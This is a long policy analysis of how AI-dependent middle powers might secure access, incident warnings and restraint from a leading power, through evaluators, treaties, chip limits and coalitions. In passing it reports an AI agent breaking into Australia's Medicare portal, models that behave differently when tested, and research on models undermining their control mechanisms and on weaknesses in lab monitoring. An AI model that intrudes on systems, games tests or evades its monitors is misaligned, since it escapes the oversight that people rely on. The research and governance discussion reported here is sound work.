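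On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again get the most powerful models before release. It was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan had lobbied for the change. When reporters asked whether it would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The US government had interrupted the access with an informal request and could do so again.

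Tests before release also miss dangers that arise while a developer's staff use a model internally, which they may do for months before the public gets it. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release is inadequate for this reason. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal one.

Most other governments see less than Britain does. *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, published by the American company Scale AI in early 2025, described a network of ten nations, including Canada, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, whose institutes shared information about testing. Scale AI was developing tests with the US institute that would let a developer test a model once and, if it chose, share the results with the whole network. Kenya could therefore consult the other institutes, but it had no right through the network to examine an American model.

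Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents are not enough to show compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission has much less power under the Act when a developer withholds a model from sale, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. An American order could also forbid the access that European law requires, and the company would then be unable to comply with both.

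### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman each promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. In talks over the terms, both companies still wanted strict control over what the evaluators published as late as 5 October, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

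Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. It gave six METR employees company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can make METR remove information in narrow, predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

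Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights or closer ties to the company. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should be independent and should not own shares in the developer they assess. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms.

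OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the mechanisms meant to control them.

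Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved. A researcher interviewed for the report said that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal messages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that they had less access than Altman had promised. OpenAI says it expects to deepen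 the relationships over time. In early December 2026, METR had something close to an employee's access at Anthropic, while OpenAI's assessors were a few weeks into a much more limited arrangement.

Outside reviewers have been willing to criticise the companies that admit them. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey that provided little evidence about the risk. Lack of time may constrain reviewers more. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site at OpenAI and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than people. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the researchers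 acknowledged this limitation of their analysis in their own report.

None of these arrangements gives a foreign government any rights. Canada can read what METR publishes, but it can't ask METR to look into something, see what Anthropic removed, or object if the company ends the arrangement. A dependent state could ask for one of its own testers to join an embedded team, or for its testing institute to receive the full report in confidence. The company would have to agree, and after the events of September it would probably ask Washington first.

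### What would a duty to warn look like?

Evaluators may take months to publish a finding, which is too slow for a country whose systems an AI agent has just entered. An agreement on incidents would have to specify which events require a warning, how quickly it must arrive, who receives it, and what happens to a party that fails to give one. Existing rules offer some precedents.

| Existing rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty for silence |
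|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) | A radioactive release that may cross a border and endanger another state | "Forthwith" | The states it may affect and the International Atomic Energy Agency | None, though some disputes can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Mainly incidents that kill or injure people, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority if lives are in danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
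| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious incidents, such as theft of a model's weights or disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Governments negotiated the nuclear convention within months of the Chernobyl disaster. The Soviet reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the outside world learned of it two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation. Under the convention, a state must report accidents at private companies under its jurisdiction as well as at its own facilities. It must also name a contact point that is available at all hours, which could have prevented the delay of almost 36 hours before anyone noticed OpenAI's email to Australia.

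California's trigger would suit dependent states poorly, because nobody was hurt in the Medicare breach. A more useful agreement would require a warning whenever a developer's agent enters a system in a partner country without permission, even if it does no damage. It could also cover serious flaws that a model discovers in software on which a partner's hospitals or power stations depend. This would produce many trivial reports, so developers might send minor cases in a weekly batch.

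The deadline should allow an incomplete first warning. The EU's main cybersecurity law already requires an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. But these periods start only when a company becomes aware of the incident, and OpenAI took about two months to find the Medicare breach, so the agreement would also have to require developers to monitor their agents and keep records. According to METR's list of its work, reviewers spent three weeks attacking the internal monitoring systems at Anthropic and then OpenAI, in March and October 2026, and found new weaknesses at both.

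The nuclear convention's biggest weakness is that a state that stays silent faces no automatic penalty. For AI, the leading power could fine its own developers for failing to warn a partner. A partner with a large enough market could also fine them.

### The two claims that outsiders would have to verify

A promise of restraint concerns what the leading power might do on purpose, whereas warnings concern accidents. *Demonstrating Restraint* explains that to believe such a promise, outsiders would have to verify that the AI systems they know about cannot or will not help subdue other countries, and that there are no powerful systems they do not know about.

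Testing is the most mature way to check a known system. Testers can make thousands of harmful requests and record which ones the model refuses. But this can't prove that the model will always refuse, because someone may later find a wording that the testers missed. The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, as Apollo Research found in earlier work with OpenAI. Researchers can also search a model's internal calculations for hidden aims, as Goodfire is doing with OpenAI's models, but they can't yet rule out such aims.

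Even a perfect test would cover only the copy the testers saw. Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing. To detect such changes, testers could record a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight does, and compare it with the fingerprint of the copy in use. But they would have to trust the computer that reported the fingerprint, and a defence ministry will not readily let foreigners inspect its classified servers. Anthropic does not share the architecture of its models even with METR.

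*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would stop the development of superintelligence. Governments would look for hidden systems by tracing AI chips from the factories, checking for unexplained electricity use, inspecting suspicious sites, and relying on spies and whistleblowers. Arms control inspectors and police already use similar methods, but no government has yet combined them to account for the world's AI chips.

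The proposal would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and prohibit anyone from keeping more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips provide outside a monitored site. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, sixteen chips would need about five years to reach the banned level, while 100,000 would need about seven hours. Anyone trying to reach it quickly in secret would therefore need a large building with a lot of electricity, which inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding.

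But a small error in the count could be serious. If inspectors traced 98 per cent of ten million chips, the missing 200,000 would fill two such buildings. Better training methods also reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. Scher and colleagues propose restricting some research for this reason, although researchers' ideas are much harder to monitor than chips.

Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips in a declared data centre were doing, since the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant monitoring devices on the chips, but these still need development, so human inspectors would have to be on site at first.

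Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more optimistic about verification. In *The Manhattan Trap*, they argue that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, and that verification has worked in the past when such distinctions were easy to make. Their first claim looks doubtful now, because the companies trying to build the most powerful systems also sell their models to millions of customers.

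A middle power would have little control over any of this. Under the proposed treaty, the United States and China would initially run the executive council, though states with significant power or leverage over AI might join later. Each would have good reason to check whether the other was secretly building superintelligence, but much less reason to check how the other was treating a middle power such as Brazil.

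### Sovereignty in a model's specification

Some proposals would make the leader's promise hard to break by building it into the technology. The simplest uses the model specification, a document in which a developer describes how a model should behave. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that American specifications should include respect for other countries' sovereignty, a principle the United States has already accepted in the UN Charter. Developers would then train their models to follow the specification, for example by rewarding answers that people judge consistent with it. If an official asked for a plan to shut down Canada's power grid, the model should refuse.

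The developer could remove this limit with further training, and the government could order it to do so. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic in March 2026 suggests that officials would resist such limits. *Demonstrating Restraint* proposes ways to make removal harder, such as a public process for changing the specification, audits whenever anyone removes a guarantee, and tight control over who can use the unrestricted versions.

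The main objection is that developers can't yet make models follow a specification reliably. Sovereignty is also hard to define. The clause would have to specify whether a model may help draft sanctions, or spy on a government that is planning an attack. But even an imperfect clause would be useful if it were public, because partners would see if the leader removed it. Forethought, a research organisation, recommends that middle powers demand to see the specifications of powerful models that the US government uses.

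### Limits in the chips

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are a proposed way to enforce limits through the chips. A secure processor in a tamper-resistant case would monitor an AI chip's activity and block any work that broke the agreed rules. The partners could require several governments to approve any change to those rules, so the leader could not change them on its own. The technology may need several more years of development.

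The leader would have the best chance of removing the limits, because it would have the chips in its own buildings and plenty of time to take them apart. It could also make new chips without the device. Partners that help make the chips could check that each one leaves the factory with the device inside, but not what happens to it afterwards.

Nuclear weapons offer a partial precedent for building a promise into technology. American warheads have electronic locks, called permissive action links, which stop a rogue officer, or anyone else, from using them without authorisation. They show that engineers can build dependable locks into weapons, but they do not stop the government itself, which has the codes.

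The most serious objection is that a chip can't easily separate dangerous abilities from useful ones. A rule might stop a model from learning to carry out cyberattacks, but the same model could still help engineers design better sensors and motors, which an army could use in weapons. A rule strict enough to prevent this would also block much ordinary science, and the leader would be unlikely to accept it.

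### A switch in the partners' hands

Forethought proposes that middle powers that supply the United States with chips should eventually demand "kill switches" on American data centres. If Washington cut off their access to frontier AI, they could destroy the data centres. This goes further than using computers hosted abroad as collateral, because they could disable machines on American soil.

A less violent version might use chips that need a new digital permit every month. The partners would issue permits as long as the United States kept its promise, and the chips would stop working without them. As with FlexHEGs, the United States could try to alter or replace the chips. It might also collect enough permits in advance to keep the chips running through a dispute.

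One objection is that no American president is likely to let foreigners shut down computers that American hospitals and banks depend on. Anyone who stole the means to shut them down could cause a disaster. The partners would also hurt themselves if they did this, since many of their own services might run in the same data centres.

Requiring several partners to act together would reduce the danger of misuse, but it would also weaken the threat. Suppose five partners each hold a key, and each has a 2 per cent chance every year of misusing it or losing it to a thief. If one key is enough, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is almost 10 per cent a year. If three are needed, the chance falls to about 1 in 13,000, assuming no thief can steal several keys at once.

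But the partners may also be afraid to use their keys after a real breach. If each has only a 30 per cent chance of using its key, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one will, but only a 16 per cent chance that at least three will. A leader might well take that 16 per cent risk.

### Could an AI refuse its own government?

Forethought's most ambitious proposal is for the United States to design any future superintelligence to refuse to help America subdue middle powers. The system could make the United States very rich and defend it, but would not attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. If this worked, even a country far behind in AI would be safe from American coercion.

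The best argument for the proposal is that the United States might not give up much. If it does not want to rule other countries, it loses an option it would never have used. In return, those countries would be more willing to cooperate and less likely to sabotage its data centres or threaten nuclear war.

However, the refusal would have to still work if the government changed its mind. Officials could retrain the system, switch it off, or use another one not trained to refuse. Any of these would break the promise, so the refusal would have to cover every powerful system in the country and withstand attempts to replace them.

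The refusal would also have to pass to later models, which AI systems increasingly help build. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers a system that would help develop a successor only if the successor had the same guarantee. Nobody knows how to train a model to do this reliably. Even if each generation had a 95 per cent chance of passing the refusal on, the refusal would have only about a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten generations.

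Forethought accepts that a truly binding version would require the United States to hand military and political power to AI permanently, so that neither passing new laws nor sending the army to destroy the data centres could undo it. To verify the promise, a partner would have to judge whether the American government could defeat the AI if it tried, which Forethought compares to predicting who would win a civil war.

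Dependent states have their own reason to be wary of an AI whose goals cannot be changed. If training went wrong and gave the system a harmful aim, its makers could not correct it. Many researchers consider the ability to change an AI system's goals essential for preventing accidents. A middle power that asked for an unchangeable AI would reduce the risk of American coercion but increase the risk of humans losing control of the system, which could harm it just as badly.

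It would be safer if the government could remove a model's refusal to help attack an ally, but only slowly and in public. The law might require 90 days' notice and the approval of several officials, and the allies' testers could regularly check that the models the government uses still refuse. A president could get round this by using a secret model, so it would not protect an ally in the worst case. But if the government removed the refusal openly, the ally would have three months to prepare, and officials would have to explain why they wanted a model that would help attack it.

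## How can dependent states bargain for better terms?

A leading power would have to agree to most of the checks and safeguards described so far, and it has little reason to agree unless it gets something in return. Many middle powers have something it wants, such as rare metals, land with a good power supply, or a factory that no other country can match. Writers disagree about whether such a state does better by making itself useful or by threatening to leave, and about how much several states could achieve together.

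### Managed dependence

Merchant calls her strategy for Australia "managed dependence". She thinks Australia can't build frontier models itself and can't trust Chinese ones with its most sensitive work, so it will depend on the United States whatever it does. To her, sovereignty therefore means making sure nobody can exploit this dependence. She wants Australia to have models as capable as those available inside the United States, and enough reliable American-run computing capacity on its own soil to use them for sensitive work.

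Australia would bargain at three levels. It would ask the US government for an exemption from export controls and the laboratories for prompt access to new models. It could offer companies that run data centres the Australian land, planning permission and grid connections they want in return for promises about capacity, continuity of service and price. The Australian government already publishes expectations for data-centre developers, and Merchant wants it to add these promises when it makes them mandatory standards.

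An agreement at one level can fail because of what happens at another. Washington might honour its commitments while a laboratory raised its prices, or both might honour theirs while the data centres ran short of chips. Merchant also expects that several public agreements would make a cut-off politically damaging. But Britain had memoranda with three laboratories in June 2026 and still lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else.

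Merchant accepts that an agreement lasts only as long as the leading power's interest in it. At a White House meeting in October 2025, Trump and Albanese agreed on a critical minerals framework and committed to developing a technology deal. She concludes that Australia's minerals and defence ties got it into the talks, but it will need more leverage to get good terms.

### Which assets give a state leverage?

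Merchant's three tests for an asset are that the AI supply chain cannot work without it, the United States cannot design around it, and the ally is its main or only source. The table applies these tests to three Australian assets she considers (with two minerals shown separately) and to three from elsewhere.

| Asset | Critical to the supply chain? | Hard to design around? | Scarce? |
|---|---|---|---|
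| Australian neodymium and praseodymium | Yes, for magnets in data-centre equipment | Yes, in the near term | Yes, about 68% of projected supply from outside China in 2030 |
| Australian gallium | Yes, for making some chips | Yes, in the near term | Not yet, at about 32% of projected supply from outside China, or 55% with a second plant |
| Australian data centres | Yes | Yes | Not for running models, but possibly for training them |
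| Australian safety evaluation | Merchant thinks so | Merchant thinks so | Only for classified work, if at all |
| Dutch lithography machines | Yes | Yes | Yes, one company makes the most advanced ones |
| Taiwanese AI chips | Yes | Yes | Yes, but less so as factories open in Arizona |
| South Korean memory chips | Yes | Yes, for current AI chips | Partly, because an American company also makes them |

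The mineral figures are projections that assume every announced plant opens on time and runs at full capacity. They also leave out China, which produces about 98 per cent of the world's gallium. Australia's share matters much more when Beijing blocks exports, as it did with gallium in December 2024, than when American buyers can get Chinese supplies. China can also flood the market to put other producers out of business. Australia's planned mineral reserve includes a guaranteed minimum price to keep its plants open if that happens. But the first gallium plant would produce only 100 tonnes a year, an amount a rich country could stockpile.

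Hosting data centres that run models gives a state little bargaining power, because many other countries can host them too. American cloud companies have disclosed plans to invest about $36 billion in India, $18 billion in Japan and $16.5 billion in Australia. Merchant sees a better opportunity in hosting the computers that train new frontier models, because new data centres in Virginia wait four to seven years for a grid connection. The United States would have to trust the host, and it already trusts Australia with the Pine Gap intelligence base. But Canada has similar ties, as well as land and hydropower, and Washington has been willing to put very large data centres in the United Arab Emirates, a much less close ally.

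Safety evaluation looks like an even weaker source of leverage. Australia's institute gets about A$7.5 million a year, compared with £66 million for Britain's. Merchant therefore wants it to concentrate on national security work and to bring together the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, to test adversaries' models. That could be useful to Washington, but the British institute's loss of early access in September doesn't suggest that the White House considers an ally's testers indispensable.

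ASML's machines pass all three tests more clearly than anything Australia has, but they are awkward to use as a threat. ASML sells them to chipmakers, above all in Taiwan and South Korea, so the Dutch government could not cut the supply of new American AI chips without also hurting countries uninvolved in the dispute. Machines already in factories would keep working for some time. ASML also makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate against the same product.

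Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and two South Korean companies make most of the fast memory they need. If either supply stopped, American AI companies would be hurt within months. But Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter China, so it could hardly stop exporting the chips without risking its own survival.

### Indispensable, or free to leave?

Merchant adds a fourth test for states that are not close American allies, which is whether they can credibly threaten to withhold the asset. She considers such a threat incoherent for Australia, because Washington's trust in Australia is part of what makes Australian assets valuable to the United States. Australia got advanced defence technology through AUKUS without threatening to close American bases.

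Forethought argues that a middle power without a credible alternative can only plead. Under its plan, middle powers would first keep as much economic and military leverage as they could while AI advanced, then use it to obtain American AI that refuses to subdue other countries. In the first stage, they would continue to supply chips and diplomatic support to the United States. In return, their companies would get frontier AI on the same terms as American companies, and their armed forces would get comparable access. If Washington refused, they would sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Forethought concedes that few governments would consider this today.

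A simple bargaining model shows how the two kinds of advice are related. Suppose cooperation is worth 100 a year to the leader and its ally together, and without a deal the leader would have 60 and the ally 10. If they split the remaining 30 evenly, the ally ends up with 25. If the ally becomes more useful, so that the leader would have only 40 without a deal, the ally gets 35. It also gets 35 if it instead finds an alternative that would leave it with 30 if the talks fail.

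An ally may not be able to improve its fallback without making cooperation less valuable. Suppose Australia seeks closer ties with China, but security concerns limit the rise in its fallback to 12 from 10, while lost American trust lowers the value of cooperation from 100 to 90. Australia would then get 21, down from 25.

Merchant's position also has a gap. If Australia will supply its minerals whatever happens, Washington gets them without giving anything in return, and Australia's usefulness leaves Washington no worse off if they fail to reach a deal. Australia can partly close this gap without threatening anyone. It can honour its existing contracts but delay approving the next mine or data centre until it has the access terms it wants. Withholding a new favour is much less hostile than imposing an embargo.

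Merchant's advice suits Australia, Japan and Britain, whose security ties to Washington make a turn to China implausible. Forethought's advice suits states that already deal with both leading powers. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls South Korea, Singapore and India "technological swing states", which have technical ability and some freedom to choose sides. They can delay commitments, work with each power on different matters, and help make rival systems of rules compatible. In July, the month Kimi K3 appeared, China gave such states another option to point to by promoting a new organisation for AI cooperation. But South Korea hosts American troops and has less freedom than India.

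Forethought focuses mainly on Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which hold some of the best assets but mostly cannot credibly threaten to turn to China. Taiwan is least able to do so because China claims its territory. The European Union can also restrict American companies in its large market, which doesn't require buying anything from Beijing.

Some of Forethought's other suggestions involve no threat. Middle powers could host secure data centres in return for guaranteed access, or buy large stakes in AI companies once these go public. They could also use more AI, so that a cut-off would cost the companies more revenue. The last idea is partly self-defeating, because a country that uses more AI also loses more from a cut-off.

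### How long does leverage last?

A state's leverage shrinks as the leader finds other suppliers. TSMC said in March 2025 that it intended to invest $165 billion in Arizona, and each factory that opens there makes the United States a little less dependent on Taiwan.

Suppose the leader would lose 30 a year without an ally's chips and needs four years to replace them. An embargo today would lose it 120. If it starts building replacements now, it would lose only 30 from an embargo three years from now. If it would gain 50 by breaking its promise to the ally, the ally's embargo threat stops working after about two years and four months.

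A state that uses its leverage can lose it sooner, because the target looks for other suppliers. Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and South Korea responded by building up its own producers (Liu, 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). But replacing a supplier can be slow. After China cut rare earth shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan helped finance an Australian producer, Lynas, to reduce its dependence. A decade later, Japan still bought most of its rare earths from China. ASML's machines are probably harder to replace than either the chemicals or the rare earths.

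Some assets may gain value as AI improves. Forethought points out that AI creates wealth only when combined with factories, workers, practical knowledge and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If several AI companies compete on price, much of the gain could go to the owners of these assets. A country that designs a thousand new medicines with AI still needs somewhere to make them. But AI could also help the United States build and run such factories at home.

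All this favours bargaining early, as both Merchant and Forethought recommend. Merchant thinks the country that first hosts large-scale training could keep that position for decades because the sites are expensive to replace. Dependent states should also use an early bargain to secure benefits that will outlast their leverage, such as a statute with a long notice period or a model installed on their own classified servers.

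### Bargaining together

Suppose an American company wants to build two data centres abroad and five countries could host them. Each site is worth 20 to the company, and guaranteeing a host access to the company's models would cost the company 8. If all five countries insist on the guarantee, the company will agree and still gain 12 per site. But if they compete, a country that asks for nothing will win a site, so the others will probably drop the demand too.

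To prevent this, middle powers could agree on terms that each will require before hosting a data centre or signing a technology deal. The terms might include simultaneous release of new models, notice before any restriction, and prompt warning of accidents. The three countries that don't get a site would be tempted to undercut the others, so the guarantee should cover all five wherever the company builds.

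The members could also borrow a rule from trade agreements, under which any better terms one member obtains automatically extend to the rest. Washington would then find it harder to tempt a single member away with a special offer, because it would have to give the others the same terms. The rule would be less attractive to a country like Britain or Australia, which may believe that its intelligence ties would get it a better deal alone.

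The evidence is mixed on whether a dependent state can get better terms by bargaining alone. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* warns that a special relationship exposes a country to coercion, and says the United States has used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain. The council's *Middle powerhouse* adds that Britain, outside the EU, lacks the scale to resist pressure from the countries it depends on for AI. But Britain regained early access to frontier models in October 2026 after its minister lobbied alone.

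Liu recommends small coalitions whose members have complementary strengths and trust each other. That seems right for bargaining over access, since a large group takes longer to agree and includes more members that the leader might tempt away. The members' assets matter more than their number. Just five countries, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could together stop most production of advanced AI chips. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely heavily on American forces, so they would probably do better with modest demands, such as ninety days' notice, than with an ultimatum.

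### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

A 2025 proposal would have middle powers use joint pressure to stop any country, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence. It assumes that neither superpower will cooperate at first.

The agreement would take effect only once its members had at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population, so no member would have to confront a superpower alone. Together, the European Union and India could roughly meet both thresholds. Without India or China, the members would have to recruit several of the other most populous countries, because rich middle powers have too few people.

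Members would accept checks on their own AI research, perhaps using a system like the one Scher and colleagues designed. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of AI services from them. The agreement would list the kinds of research it prohibits and the penalty for each. If a country outside the agreement pursued increasingly dangerous research, the members would together move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then to broad embargoes, and finally to complete economic isolation.

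In extreme cases, members could claim a right to use force in self-defence by arguing that some AI research is as dangerous as an armed attack. The UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments would deny that training a model qualifies. An attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also start the kind of war the agreement is supposed to prevent.

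The superpowers would join once staying out meant losing too much trade. As membership grew, non-members would lose more trade, which would lead more of them to join. Eventually the United States or China might see that joining first could isolate its rival, which would then have to follow. For this to work, each superpower would have to believe that inspectors could detect cheating by the other, and care more about trade than about winning the AI race. According to the proposal, even complete isolation may not stop a superpower that thinks superintelligence is close.

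The early members would also make a serious sacrifice, because limiting American AI services could leave their hospitals and banks without the models they use against hackers. A government might accept that if it believes superintelligence could kill everyone, but one that is mainly worried about losing access to Fable 5 would be inflicting on itself the harm it fears from Washington.

### Can middle powers influence frontier development at all?

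Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that attempts to steer American and Chinese developers from abroad are failing. The EU has repeatedly delayed enforcement of its AI Act, and he expects any developer that finds a rule too burdensome to ask Washington for help. He sees no way for the United Nations to impose limits that a major power opposes. He thinks rules that use a large market to influence foreign companies work best when few politicians are paying attention, and AI is now a major political issue everywhere.

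Leicht thinks the attempts also do harm. A government has limited influence in Washington, and people at home will stop listening to advocates who want to use it for the benefit of the whole world. In the United States, safety proposals become easier to dismiss as European or internationalist. Leicht admires how honestly the treaty proposal describes what stopping superintelligence would take, but doubts that any coalition could hold together when each member would gain so much by leaving. He would rather safety advocates helped middle powers defend themselves against misuse and share in the economic benefits of AI.

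Leicht's argument is convincing about the treaty, but less so about demands that leave developers free to build what they like. After the Medicare breach, an Australian government that demanded quick warning of accidents was plainly serving its own citizens, and such a demand would not stop a developer from training its next model.

The events of 2026 also complicate Leicht's claim that public attention makes influence harder. Attention brought American resistance to foreign rules, but it also brought pauses in training, outside evaluators and a channel between Washington and Beijing. Middle powers caused little of this, which fits Leicht's view. They may still find it easier to ask for a share in safeguards the leader has already accepted, such as incident warnings, than for new ones.

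He also says that countries with important positions in the chip supply chain have real leverage, though using it would be economically suicidal. He thinks middle powers might one day regain influence over frontier development if they first become strong by pursuing their own interests. That could be too late if superintelligence arrives within a few years. Forethought's point about shrinking leverage supports this objection, but starting early would not make a weak coalition strong enough to succeed.

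### What coalitions had done by December 2026

The broadest joint effort so far is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September 2026. Its 22 signatories come from twenty countries and the European Commission, and include the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, the Netherlands and Singapore. They ask companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They ask governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

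Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement binds nobody, sets no thresholds and creates no institution. It also includes no penalty for refusing. The organisers deliberately did not ask for a slowdown, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, hopes that the United States and China will eventually join. This approach is sensible for gathering signatures but falls well short of bargaining.

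The group also has limited leverage. The Netherlands signed, but Japan, South Korea, Britain and France were not on the launch list. By a rough count, the twenty countries have 15 per cent of the world's economic output and 6 per cent of its people. Even if all of them wanted the treaty against superintelligence, they would fall short of both thresholds.

Other joint work has been modest. A UN dialogue in Geneva in July produced a proposal to link existing discussions of AI governance. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that the proposal could help countries develop shared safety baselines but cannot counter American and Chinese dominance. In November, Nordic and Baltic ministers adopted a statement on relying less on a few digital suppliers. Norway will make the safety of frontier AI its priority when it chairs their cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic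 Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

Middle powers can agree on firmer measures. The National's *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI* (2026) cites a dozen states, including Britain, Canada and France, that backed a ban on trade with Israeli settlements in the West Bank that September. But that trade is tiny for most of them, while a dispute with Washington over AI could put their defence and their largest export market at risk.

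Britain has tried to work with other middle powers while keeping its special position in Washington. In April its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised to work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, but said this should not be seen as weakening ties with the United States, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham did not join the September statement. Stanciuc reported a day after its launch, in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026), that he was presenting Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement. That same day he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy in defence, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026).

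In November Britain and Norway signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which commits their ministers only to "explore" collaboration on computing, defence and model testing.

Burnham became more ambitious on 30 November, after Britain's AI Security Institute warned him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes a "Manchester Compact" that he wants the G20 to adopt while Britain chairs it in 2027. It would be based on human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and use of AI for the public good. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he acknowledged the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027.

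Burnham needs the consent of both superpowers because they belong to the G20. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, relaying a report by Politico in early December, says he will probably begin private talks rather than take any big step when he takes over the G20 presidency from Trump in Miami. G20 members endorsed light regulation as recently as September. Unlike the Nordic statement, a G20 agreement would include the states that host the developers, but either of those states could insist on removing anything that constrained it.

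Britain's caution also illustrates the free-rider problem. If a coalition persuades American developers to make their models safer, every country benefits, including those that never risked American retaliation. Suppose ten countries would each gain 10 if the coalition succeeded, at least six must join for it to succeed, and each member loses 4 to retaliation. Members end up with 6 and outsiders with 10, so every country would prefer that others joined instead. If exactly six join, Washington can break up the coalition by offering any one of them something worth more than 6, such as early access to the next model.

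A coalition can reduce this problem by keeping some benefits for its members. Countries outside it will still benefit from a safer model, but it can share incident warnings, test results and jointly negotiated access only with countries that accept its terms. The British institute's test results would give countries a good reason to join, but Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to "other countries" in general.

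## What protection can dependent states secure without the leading power?

A state that cannot get better terms from Washington can still spend its own money on protection. It could build a frontier model, prepare to build one in an emergency, run models that others give away, buy from China, or make its hospitals and power stations harder to damage. The table shows which of the four protections (prevention, defence, warning and restraint) each option supplies and what it costs.

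| Option | What it supplies | Cost | How soon | Who the state still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National frontier model | Defence, and prevention in its own laboratory only | Probably too much for any one middle power | Four years or more | American chipmakers and, at first, American coding agents |
| Joint frontier model | The same, for all members | About $500 billion, by one estimate | About four years | The same suppliers, and the other members |
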